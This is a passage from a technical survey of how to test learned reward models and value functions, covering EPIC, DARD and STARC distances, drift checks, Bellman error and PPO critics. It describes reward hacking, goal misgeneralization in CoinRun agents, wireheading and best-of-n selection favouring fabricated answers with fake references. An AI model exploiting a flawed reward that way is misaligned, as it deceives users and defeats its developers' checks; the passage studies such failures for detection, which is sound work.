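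In the toys example, suppose the robot's log has the toys on the floor 50% of the time, on the shelves 49.9% and in the cupboard 0.1%. With these frequencies, the average scores for leaving the three places under the shaped copy are 5.507, −4.493 and −14.493, and the overall average is 0.497. The score of 18 for moving the toys from the floor to the cupboard becomes

18 + 0.9 × (−14.493) − 5.507 − 0.9 × 0.497 = −0.998

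The original's score for the same move becomes −0.499, exactly half as much. The same is true of the other eight moves.

Only the scale still differs, and EPIC removes it by using a correlation. The tester chooses a coverage distribution, which says how much each move counts, and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards over it. The distance is

D = √[ (1 − ρ) / 2 ]

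The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The shaped copy is equivalent to the original, so the distance between them is 0.

The altered copy has a distance of 0.089 if the tester draws both the start and the end of each move from the log frequencies. The altered move then makes up one draw in 2,000, so the correlation is 0.984. If the tester weights the three places equally, the distance is 0.75. The rewards are the same in both tests, but a maker who relied on the log would probably approve a robot that repeatedly empties and refills a cupboard.

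### What EPIC promises about regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret. If R_A is the true reward, and the agent follows the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A, then

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K links the coverage distribution to what the agents actually do. At no time step may either policy be more than K times as likely to make a given move as the coverage distribution is. The proof is for finitely many situations and actions, and a version for continuous ones needs an extra smoothness assumption.

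The altered copy shows how much the bound depends on K. If the toys start on the floor, the bad policy always moves them to the cupboard, while the coverage distribution gives that move a probability of 0.0005. K is therefore 2,000 and the bound is in the tens of thousands, although the loss can't exceed 10. The theorem still holds, but the bound is too loose to be useful to the makers here. K can also be hard to find, because that requires knowing where the best policies go, and the measure was meant to avoid training them.

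An advantage of EPIC is that it doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions. In one test on a three-by-three grid, two rewards led to the same best route when every step went where the agent intended. When the grid was slippery, one of them made a detour to avoid a cliff worthwhile. Using the rollout method on the non-slippery grid could have made these rewards look equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27.

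The main experiment used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a moving point must get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models on synthetic data from the true reward. One learned from reward values, one from comparisons, and two from expert demonstrations using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). To defeat the measure, they also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. They then trained policies on each reward with nine random seeds and scored the policies by the true reward, with scores closer to zero being better.

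| Reward | EPIC distance, random moves | Expert moves | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave −5.2. For the four learned models, the distance separates good from bad under every coverage distribution, and it did the same in a second maze with the wall moved. Mirage has a smaller distance than any of them on random or expert moves, but it produces one of the two worst policies. The expert goes straight to the goal, and random moves seldom reach the far side of the wall. The mixture gets round the wall and then wanders, so it covers the spot where Mirage differs from the true reward.

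AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies scored about −5 in the original maze. New policies trained on the same finished rewards did far worse, so judging a reward model by the current policy's behavior can be misleading. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the moves the original policies made but not for the moves an untrained policy tries.

### DARD

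Because EPIC is independent of the environment, it canonicalises a reward by pairing start and end situations at random, and many of these pairs are physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward model has no training data on such moves, so its scores for them are close to arbitrary and can dominate the comparison.

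Their measure, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the moves. It replaces the standard form with

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

S′ is now a situation that the transition model predicts after s, and S″ is one that it predicts after s′. Shaping still cancels, and the final step is the same Pearson distance. Most of the moves are now realistic. The exception is the move from S′ to S″ in the last term, because S″ is predicted from s′ rather than S′, but s′ and S′ are usually close enough that the move is nearly possible.

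Wulfe and colleagues compared the measures in two simulated tasks, averaging over five complete runs. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. One reward model for Bouncing Balls learned from the numerical values of a shaped version of the true reward. Policies trained on this model did at least as well as policies trained on the true reward. On random moves, the model's distance from the true reward was 0.028 under DARD and 0.690 under EPIC, and the EPIC figure is nearly the distance of an unrelated reward.

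In Reacher, EPIC wrongly ranked a model trained on comparisons as closer to the true reward than one trained on reward values, with distances of 0.165 and 0.182, although their policies earned 33 and 82 per episode respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. The gap between those distances is small for such a large difference in performance, so they wouldn't have been enough on their own to choose a safe threshold. A learned transition model gave almost the same results as the simulator when the coverage came from random moves.

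DARD does badly when every available action leads to nearly the same reward, because it is then comparing mostly noise. This happened in PointMaze, where DARD gave a fairly good reward model a distance of 0.195, while EPIC gave it 0.015. Making each time step five times longer reduced DARD's distance to 0.016. A poor transition model can also hide a real difference between rewards. If a model for self-driving cars never predicts a collision, DARD may treat two rewards that disagree only about collisions as equivalent, unless the test data contains collisions.

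The paper proves that shaping doesn't affect DARD but gives no bound on regret. A low DARD is therefore evidence, but not a guarantee, of similar behaviour in tasks like the ones tested.

### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of measures, called STAndardised Reward Comparison, that do come with guarantees. These measures also remove another harmless change, which EPIC doesn't. Suppose the robot throws a toy at a shelf and the toy lands there half the time. A reward of 10 for landing and 0 for missing has the same average as a reward of 5 for either, so both rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next situations without changing the average. The term also covers any change to the reward for an impossible move.

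A STARC measure has three steps:

1. Canonicalise, using a linear function c that removes both shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Normalise, by dividing c(R) by its size n(c(R)), unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results with a suitable metric m.

For the first step, the paper suggests choosing any fixed policy, such as random actions, and working out its value function V under the reward in question. The canonicalised reward is then

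c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where the environment supplies S′. This V is only a measuring aid and has nothing to do with the value function the robot has learned. The tester needs to be able to sample from the environment but doesn't need a formula for it.

In the toys example, the distance runs from 0 to 2 when the other two steps use random actions and Euclidean length. The shaped copy scores 0 and the altered copy 1.51. This version of the distance detects the altered move because it counts every move equally, however rarely it appears in the log. If the makers estimated the distance from logged moves alone, they would have the same coverage problem as before.

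To state the guarantee, let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under R₁, and J₂(π) its total under R₂. Suppose someone uses R₂ to choose between two policies and moves from π₁ to π₂, which R₂ rates at least as highly. For every STARC distance d, there is a constant U such that the loss under R₁ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The bracket is the gap between the best and worst totals that any policy can achieve, so the bound limits the loss as a share of that gap. It covers every such pair of policies, not just the optimal ones. There is also a lower bound, with another constant L: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least L times the bracket times d. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Any other measure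 with both an upper and a lower bound of this kind differs from a STARC measure by at most constant factors.

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither bound under this definition of regret. A counterexample to the upper bound starts with two tiny rewards that are exact opposites and adds the same large reward to both, only on moves that are impossible in the environment. The addition doesn't change what any policy earns, so the best policy for one reward is still the worst for the other. But the large shared part dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance can be made as close to zero as one likes by shrinking the opposite parts.

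This result is compatible with the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, although the two seem to contradict each other. Their bound contains ‖R_A‖₂, the size of the true reward, which can be large even when the best and worst policies differ very little in return. A regret of 0.01 is small relative to a reward of size 1, but if the best and worst policies differ by only 0.01, it is the largest regret possible. Skalse and colleagues argue that the share of the available reward that is lost matters more, and they are surely right when the question is whether a reward model is safe to optimise.

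The lower bound fails because EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that always rank policies identically. In the paper's example, both rewards apply only to one action in one situation, but they divide the reward differently between two possible outcomes. Under either, the best policy is to take that action as often and as early as possible. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound across arbitrary environments, since in some of them actions make no difference and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment first. The loss of generality is worthwhile for a robot that stays in one house, but a company that ships one reward model to thousands of houses has more use for a measure that doesn't assume a particular environment.

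Skalse and colleagues also object that DARD's transformation isn't a form of shaping, so it might change how a reward ranks policies, and that impossible transitions can still affect its last term. Their example is a loop of three states in which the next state doesn't depend on the action. Every possible transition gives zero reward. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance there, although every policy gets zero reward under both.

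To compare the measures in practice, they generated random environments with 32 states and four actions and calculated the regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC measure with the same Euclidean steps. STARC's correlation rose to 0.873 when they added up absolute differences instead of squares. EPIC's standard form was very sensitive to these choices, and one combination of them had a correlation of 0.052.

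These results favour STARC, but its distances are still hard to interpret. The theorems prove that U and L exist but not that they are close together, so a distance of 0.2 doesn't give a useful limit on the loss. Estimating the distance from samples also adds error. In a continuous version of Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, though the correct value is 0. A reward with a second, less valuable target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The ranking is right, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would have raised a false alarm.

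### Distance over time as a drift test

Wulfe and colleagues propose using reward distances on systems that keep learning after deployment. Developers would retrain the reward model on all the data so far, then compare it with the previous version on that version's validation data. If the distance is small, they would deploy. If it's large, they would first inspect the cases where the two rewards disagree. The paper presents this as part of a validation procedure but doesn't test it.

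The procedure would catch a sudden change but could miss a slow one. Ten updates that each move the reward by 0.05 can move it by as much as 0.5 in total, yet each would stay under a threshold of 0.1. The robot's makers should therefore also compare each copy with a fixed version 0. The procedure could also miss a change if the validation data is old, because old data contains few of the moves that a new policy will discover. For example, the altered copy of the toys reward would pass if the cupboard hardly appeared in the log.

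Like any distance between two copies, distance to version 0 doesn't show whether a change is drift or a correction. To distinguish them, the makers also need to plot the distance to a reference they trust, such as a reward model fitted to a small set of careful inspections.

As a simple example, suppose the robot's ratings from March to June come from a reward model that scores each finished job, and that on careful inspection the shelves score 10, the cupboard 2 and the floor 0. Because the robot makes only one decision, canonicalising just removes a constant. The Pearson distances are as follows.

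| Copy | Shelves, cupboard, floor | Distance to March | Distance to reference | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 8, 4, 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| April | 116, 108, 100 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| June | 8, 9, 0 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 8 |
| After retraining | 8, 4, 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

April's large numbers no longer matter. In June both lines rise, which indicates drift. If the makers had only started keeping copies in June, their first line would have risen from 0 to 0.31 when they fixed the problem, exactly as it did when the problem arose. Only the second line, falling from 0.46 to 0.17, would have shown that the change was a correction. If the first line rises while the second stays flat, the change has probably replaced one mistake with another.

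The reference can be imperfect. EPIC, DARD and STARC all obey the triangle inequality, so if the reference is within 0.05 of the intended goal, each version's distance to the goal is within 0.05 of its plotted distance to the reference. If the plotted distance rises by more than 0.1 between two versions, the later version must be further from the goal, at least on the transitions the test covers. Establishing the 0.05 bound is difficult because someone has to query the goal itself.

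Gleave and colleagues come closest to testing the second line. They measured the EPIC distance to the true reward at intervals while their four PointMaze reward models were training, and this distance closely followed the regret of policies trained on each intermediate version. The result is encouraging, but those models were learning a known reward, whereas a drifting model would be moving away from an unknown one.

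Even with a perfect reference, regret can't be inferred from distance near the point where the robot's top-rated plan changes. If the cupboard's rating in the toys example rises from 7.9 to 8.1, the distance to the reference barely changes, from 0.41 to 0.42, but the cupboard becomes the robot's first choice and regret jumps from 0 to 8. An alarm set at a fixed distance will therefore sometimes sound too early or too late, and the makers should check directly whether the top-rated plan has changed.

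Before setting an alarm, a team needs to know how much the measured distance varies when nothing is wrong. They can rescale version 0, apply potential shaping to it, and compare the result with the original. The distance should be zero. They can also retrain version 0 on the same data with a different random seed and measure the distance to the retrained version. A later distance should count as a sign of drift only if it is clearly larger than both.

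When there is no trusted reference, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models with different methods or data and checking which ones are close together. They think a large cluster is more likely to be correct, because several methods reached a similar answer. This seems reasonable when the methods make different mistakes. Agreement is much less reassuring if all the models learned from the same owner's approval scores, since they could all make the same mistake about the cupboard.

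### Reward models for language models

The experiments with EPIC, DARD and STARC described above all use small simulated environments, but part of the mathematics carries over easily to a reward model that scores a language model's complete responses. Each request is then a one-step decision, and if every response leads to the same end state, shaping can only add a number that depends on the request. A tester can remove that number by subtracting each request's average score over a fixed set of responses, and then correlate the two versions' remaining scores. The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of moves did in PointMaze, because samples from last year's policy will contain few of the tricks that this year's policy has learned.

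Doubling every reward doesn't affect an agent that simply maximises its total reward. But developers usually train language models with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and doubling the scores then has the same effect as halving the weight of that penalty. In the earlier KL penalty example, it would raise the robot's use of the cupboard from 73% to 88%. All three measures would give a distance of zero between the original and doubled reward models, so developers who use a KL penalty should also record the spread of the scores.

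## Checking a value function against its own reward

Reward distances don't measure errors in the value function. The household robot could have a perfect reward model and still choose badly because its value function misjudges what a situation will lead to. The makers can look for these errors without knowing the intended goal, by comparing the value function with the rewards that follow. But the most convenient way to do this can miss very large errors.

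### What makes a value function correct

For a fixed policy π, the correct value of a situation s is the average discounted reward that follows when the agent starts in s and acts according to π:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The correct value depends on the reward, the policy and how the world responds. If the owner moves the bin to the garden, standing in the hall with a full dustpan becomes less valuable, even though the reward and the policy haven't changed. If the robot learns its values by simulating the future in its own model of the house, values that are correct for that model can still be wrong for the real house.

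Testing whether value equals reward would be a mistake, because value also counts later rewards. If the owner enters 8 just before the robot's battery dies and a string of negative scores begins, the reward is high but the value should be low. A better test uses the Bellman equation, which correct values satisfy in every situation:

V^π(s) = E[ r + γV^π(s′) ]

The value of a situation is the average, over what might happen next, of the next reward plus the discounted value of the situation the agent ends up in.

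### Two kinds of error

Let V be the learned value function. Its value error is its distance from the truth, and its Bellman error is the disagreement between its own successive estimates:

value error: Δ(s) = V(s) − V^π(s)

Bellman error: ε(s) = V(s) − E[ r + γV(s′) ]

The temporal-difference error is a one-sample estimate of the Bellman error with the sign reversed. Engineers can estimate the Bellman error from a log of the robot's moves, but to calculate the value error they would need the true values, which they don't have. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) explains why the Bellman error can be a very poor substitute for the value error. The paper deals with the values of actions in situations, but the same argument applies to the values of situations alone.

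Combining the definitions gives

ε(s) = Δ(s) − γE[ Δ(s′) ]

so errors in the same direction largely cancel. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every value is 100 too high. The Bellman error is then only 100 − 99 = 1. A second value function, whose values are 1 too high or 1 too low at random, also has an average Bellman error of 1, although it is a hundred times more accurate. In general, with this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 along the policy's own path is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

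A value error that affects one plan but not its rivals is dangerous because it can change which plan looks best. An equal error everywhere would do little harm. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the value error in a situation equals the discounted sum of the Bellman errors there and in all the situations that follow, so any value error must produce a nonzero Bellman error somewhere among them. If the Bellman error is zero everywhere the policy can go, the values are correct, but a log rarely covers all of those situations.

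### A chain with no visible error

Suppose the robot considers carrying the toys from the hall to the landing and then to the attic. Neither move earns a reward, but the owner will later find the toys in the attic and enter −10, which ends the episode. The log contains the two moves but not what happens in the attic, and the value function estimates the attic's value at 10. With γ at 0.9, the numbers are as follows.

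| Situation | In the log? | True value | Learned value | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Yes | −8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 16.2 |
| Landing | Yes | −9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Attic | No | −10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

For the landing, the check is 9 − (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 0, and for the hall it is 8.1 − (0 + 0.9 × 9) = 0. Any other guess x for the attic would also pass, with 0.9x for the landing and 0.81x for the hall, so infinitely many value functions fit the log. More repetitions of the same two moves wouldn't narrow them down. If putting the toys on the shelves is worth 5, the robot will choose the attic and lose 13.1 points.

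Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that any measure calculated from an incomplete log of another policy's behaviour will have failures of this kind.

### How far apart the errors are in practice

They tested this on five standard simulated bodies that learn to run or hop. For each body, they trained value functions for an expert policy using three methods. Bellman residual minimisation reduces the Bellman error directly. Fitted Q-evaluation moves each estimate towards a target that it temporarily holds fixed. The third method fits the estimates to the returns, which are the discounted sums of the rewards that followed.

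The first comparison used a single run of 1,000 steps that contained every relevant move, so missing data could not explain the results. Each cell shows the average Bellman error followed by the average value error.

| Task | Residual minimisation | Fitted Q-evaluation | Fitting returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41 / 23.39 | 0.76 / 8.89 | 2.76 / 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07 / 5.54 | 0.12 / 1.13 | 0.36 / 0.50 |
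| Walker2d | 0.16 / 8.87 | 0.16 / 1.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42 / 16.02 | 0.20 / 0.33 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12 / 4.50 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.06 |

In HalfCheetah and Hopper, the Bellman error ranks the three methods in the reverse of the correct order. In Walker2d, it is nearly the same for all three, although their value errors differ by a factor of 30. In Ant, it ranks them correctly.

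Bellman error was a less reliable guide to value error when data was missing. In a second experiment, noisier versions of the expert policy collected the data. As the noise in the HalfCheetah data rose from zero to its highest level, the mean squared Bellman error under residual minimisation fell from 0.96 to 0.09, while the value error rose from 3% to 50% of the average true value. At one intermediate noise level, fitted Q-evaluation had a much higher mean squared Bellman error than residual minimisation (about 2,442 against 0.70) but a lower value error (12% against 47%).

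The Bellman error is still somewhat useful. Among value functions trained by the same method, it correlated strongly with the value error on data from the policy under evaluation. The correlations were 0.74 to 0.99 for residual minimisation and 0.72 to 0.81 for fitted Q-evaluation, except in Humanoid, where the latter was 0.11. On slightly noisy data, the correlation for residual minimisation turned negative in all five tasks. The robot's makers should therefore investigate when the Bellman error rises on the robot's current behaviour, but they shouldn't be much reassured by a fall, especially on old logs.

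These simulations were also deterministic. In a real house, a plan might earn 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its correct value is 5, but every outcome differs from that value by 5, so the logged prediction errors would never settle at zero, even with perfect values.

### Comparing estimates with what follows

The alternative is to start in a situation, let the policy continue acting, and add up the discounted rewards. Averaging the totals from many of these rollouts gives an estimate of the true value that doesn't rely on the value function's other estimates. In the attic example, a single rollout from the hall that ran to the end would return −8.1, whereas the value function predicted 8.1.

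The number of rollouts needed depends on how random the outcomes are. If a plan succeeds or fails with equal probability, nine rollouts give an estimate with a standard error of 0.17, and 256 rollouts reduce it to 0.03. A robot can't restore a house to the same state 256 times, so its makers would have to use a simulator and trust that it resembles the house. Text is easier because, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO*, a language model can restart from any point in an answer if it receives the text so far. The check still takes many continuations. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, checked 64 responses at 19 intermediate points each, with 128 to 256 continuations per point, for a total of between 156,000 and 311,000.

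Rollouts can miss rare disasters. If one continuation in 1,000 ends with the robot starting a kitchen fire, 256 rollouts have a 77% chance of containing no fire. Short rollouts can also leave out much of what the value function is supposed to predict. With γ at 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away still carry 37% of the total weight. Rollouts also can't reveal a fault in the ground-truth reward.

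### Early attributions that nothing corrects

The choice of starting situations matters just as much. The robot that learned to value the owner's smile before it had cleaned a room makes no prediction error when the owner smiles at a clean room, and a rollout from there matches its value estimate. Because of this effect, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers", the update rule doesn't correct the wrong attribution, and the rollout doesn't reveal it to the engineers.

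Staged situations in which the smile and the clean room occur separately would expose the mistake, but ordinary experience will probably correct only half of it. A robot that overrates jokes will tell some and get less reward than it predicted. But it has no reason to clean an empty house, so it may never learn that doing so is rewarded.

The same effect can protect a good attribution. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and later learns that certain brain signals predict them too. This doesn't make the child want the signals, because candy already predicts the rewards. Byrnes sees this as one reason an agent might not come to desire the reward signal itself, which researchers call wireheading.

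He also suggests that credit may go first, and mainly, to things that come slightly before an unexpected reward, and perhaps to simple functions of what the agent senses rather than to abstract ideas. If he's right, testers should begin with features that are easy to perceive and that appeared early in training, just before the reward. The owner's smile fits this description. Blocking follows directly from the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but it's less clear how strong the effect is in a large network with many overlapping features.

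### When the critic and the policy learn different things

In the agents that Byrnes describes, the value function selects the plan, so an error in it leads directly to bad behaviour. Many systems work differently. In actor-critic methods, a policy (the actor) chooses the actions, and a value function (the critic) helps decide during training which of those choices to reinforce. Developers usually deploy the actor alone.

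*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) provides some early evidence on this from CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. The researchers traced a critic's estimates to objects on the screen, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. When they edited the network so that it no longer responded to particular hazards, the agent ran into those hazards more often. The critic and the policy shared most of their layers, so findings about one were informative about the other.

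A policy and critic that share a network can still disagree. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Their actor-critic experiments also indicated that the actor and critic can learn different substitutes for the intended goal, so a tester who examines only the critic could be wrong about what the policy will pursue. Both studies used small networks in a simple game, and in language-model training the critic is typically a separate network.

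### Critics in language-model training

The best recent measurements come from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic method. In a typical setup, a language model works through a maths problem and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The correct value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly, which testers can estimate with rollouts.

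Kazemnejad and colleagues compared a critic's predictions with values estimated from 256 rollouts per step, using a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems. Few of the predictions were within 0.05 of the rollout value early in training, but the proportion rose to 65%. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps, the critic picked the one with the highest value little more often than chance for most of training. Its errors were also larger at later steps in an answer, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data more closely.

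The usual measure of a critic's quality gave no warning. This is the explained variance, which compares the critic's misses with the overall variation in outcomes R:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that always predicts the average. The PPO critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score this high without distinguishing the steps that help from those that don't. Suppose the model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. If a critic predicts 0.95 at every step of the first kind of problem and 0.05 at every step of the second, its errors have a variance of 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for the outcomes, so its explained variance is 0.81.

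Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in a more recent model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring points in an answer, but the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. They call this value flattening and also found it in a small maze game, where the predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

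They offer two explanations. The first is that training gives every point in an answer the same target, the final outcome R. If v_t is the prediction at point t and v̄ is the average prediction over the answer, then

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)²

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. This can't be the full explanation, because the true values would still minimise the total loss with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. The second explanation is that neighbouring points share nearly all their text, so training on every point repeats almost the same update many times.

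Their remedy is to train the critic at only three or four well-separated points in each answer. This reduced its squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at three stages of the answer, and raised the policy's average score on seven maths tests from 37.6% to 45.6%. Training at three randomly placed points gave an average score of 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so using fewer points isn't enough on its own.

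A critic can also improve if it has more information. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the critic other attempts at the same problem, labelled right or wrong, while the policy received only the problem. They compared this critic with an ordinary PPO critic, again using 256 rollouts per point.

| Measure | Ordinary critic | Critic with other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error near the end of an answer | about 0.15 | about 0.05 |
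| Ranks a successful attempt above a failed one, near the end | 78% | 94% |
| Correlation with step-by-step changes in value, in the main types of reasoning | near 0 | about 0.2 |

A squared error of 0.15 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, since always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. Even the better critic therefore tracked individual steps poorly. *Le Critique* (2026) reports that extra information raised a critic's explained variance in every environment tested, but this measure can't show whether the critic had learned to judge steps.

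Explained variance is still useful for detecting a critic that has failed completely. *EVPO* (2026) finds that its sign reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts training. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), explained variance rose from 0.52 to 0.79 as a 7-billion-parameter tool-using model trained. A negative value is a clear sign of trouble, but a high value doesn't show that the critic can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

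Policies can still improve with inaccurate critics because PPO can use the critic only as a baseline, subtracting its prediction from the actual outcome. A bad baseline makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction. The risk is greater when training replaces actual outcomes with the critic's estimates at later steps, because the critic's mistakes then bias the updates.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. It compared PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and scores each answer relative to the average for several answers to the same problem. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers. On maths problems, once each update used about 1,000 answers, GRPO did better than the PPO version that relied most on its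 critic and matched the versions that relied less on theirs. Larger batches average out noise but can't remove bias from the critic.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with nine rollouts per step. Between 70% and 90% of these estimates were within 0.05 of the value estimated from 256 rollouts, partly because rollouts agree closely when success or failure is nearly certain. Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. Even so, the larger model matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in about one-third.

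Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community has largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, partly because the critics' estimates were unreliable. Systems trained without a critic have no separate value function to check, so if a learned reward model supplies their scores, the search for drift has to focus on that model.

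## Why accuracy on test comparisons does not show that a reward tracks the goal

Testers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs of outputs that people have already judged, counting how often the model gives the higher score to the output people preferred. Even 95% accuracy does not show that the reward tracks the goal. Accuracy is an average over the pairs that the testers happened to collect, whereas training moves a policy towards the outputs with the highest scores, which are likely to include any that the reward model badly overrates.

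### One overrated answer in a thousand

Suppose a reward model scores a language model's answers perfectly, except for one in every 1,000. These exceptions are fluent fabrications with fake references, and they score higher than any honest answer even though their true quality is terrible. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a fabrication, so the reward model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. A test of 1,000 random pairs has a 14% chance of containing no fabrications.

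A simple way to use the reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. If any of the n answers is an invention, the user gets an invention, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. In the table below, the quality of honest answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every invention has a quality of −10.

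| Answers sampled (n) | Chance that the user gets an invention | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.42 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.69 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.13 |

The reward model and its accuracy are the same in every row. Choosing among more answers helps at first because the reward model ranks honest answers correctly. Quality peaks at about 35 samples and then collapses. A better reward model only delays the collapse. If inventions make up one answer in 100,000, accuracy is above 99.99%, but the highest-scoring of 100,000 samples is again an invention 63% of the time.

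Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect without generating thousands of answers to each request, because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely over many updates. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. The reward model is then least reliable on the outputs that the optimised policy tends to produce.

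### When a small error is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general limit on the damage. Suppose someone chooses the option with the highest estimated worth. After a little simplification, their bound is

regret ≤ [ highest true worth − highest estimate ] + largest overestimate of any option

In the toys example, the shelves, the cupboard and the floor are truly worth 10, 2 and 0, and the robot's June ratings were 8, 9 and 0. The first part of the bound is 10 − 9 = 1. The largest overestimate is 9 − 2 = 7, for the cupboard. The bound is therefore 1 + 7 = 8, which equals the regret.

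Suppose instead that the robot had underrated the cupboard by 7, with ratings of 8, −5 and 0. The average size of the errors is still 3 points, but the robot chooses the shelves and the regret is 0. Underrating an option does little harm as long as some good option keeps a reasonable score, but a single large overestimate can cause high regret. A test that measures only the average error can't distinguish these two cases.

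Buckman and colleagues apply the result to systems that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Even unlimited data from an expert may not help, because it shows how good the expert's policy is but leaves the value of other policies uncertain. They argue that real tasks are often close to the worst case, since bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and no dataset can cover them all. Some bad policy will probably be mistaken for an excellent one. This argument is informal, but they note that researchers have often seen overestimation and poor performance together in deep reinforcement learning.

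If no estimate anywhere is wrong by more than ε, regret is at most 2ε. But a sample of comparisons can't establish a limit on the worst error.

Limiting how far the policy moves also helps. Best-of-n sampling can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was before. If n is 10, inventions that accounted for 0.1% of the original answers can account for at most 1% of the chosen ones. More generally, if no output becomes more than K times as likely as it was in the test, the average error on the policy's outputs is at most K times the average error in the test. The regret bound for EPIC contains the same kind of factor.

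The distribution of the errors matters too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a reward model whose score is the true quality plus independent noise. If the quality and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but pushing it higher never makes the outputs worse on average. In the example of the inventions, quality collapses because the errors are rare, large and all in the same direction.

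A 2026 result covers errors on outputs that the policy rarely produces. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified policy that learns to answer a single request from exact gradients. They prove that training on the reward model and training on the true reward lead to nearly the same policy if the starting probability of the misjudged outputs is no more than

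2ε / [ Δ · exp(10B²T) ]

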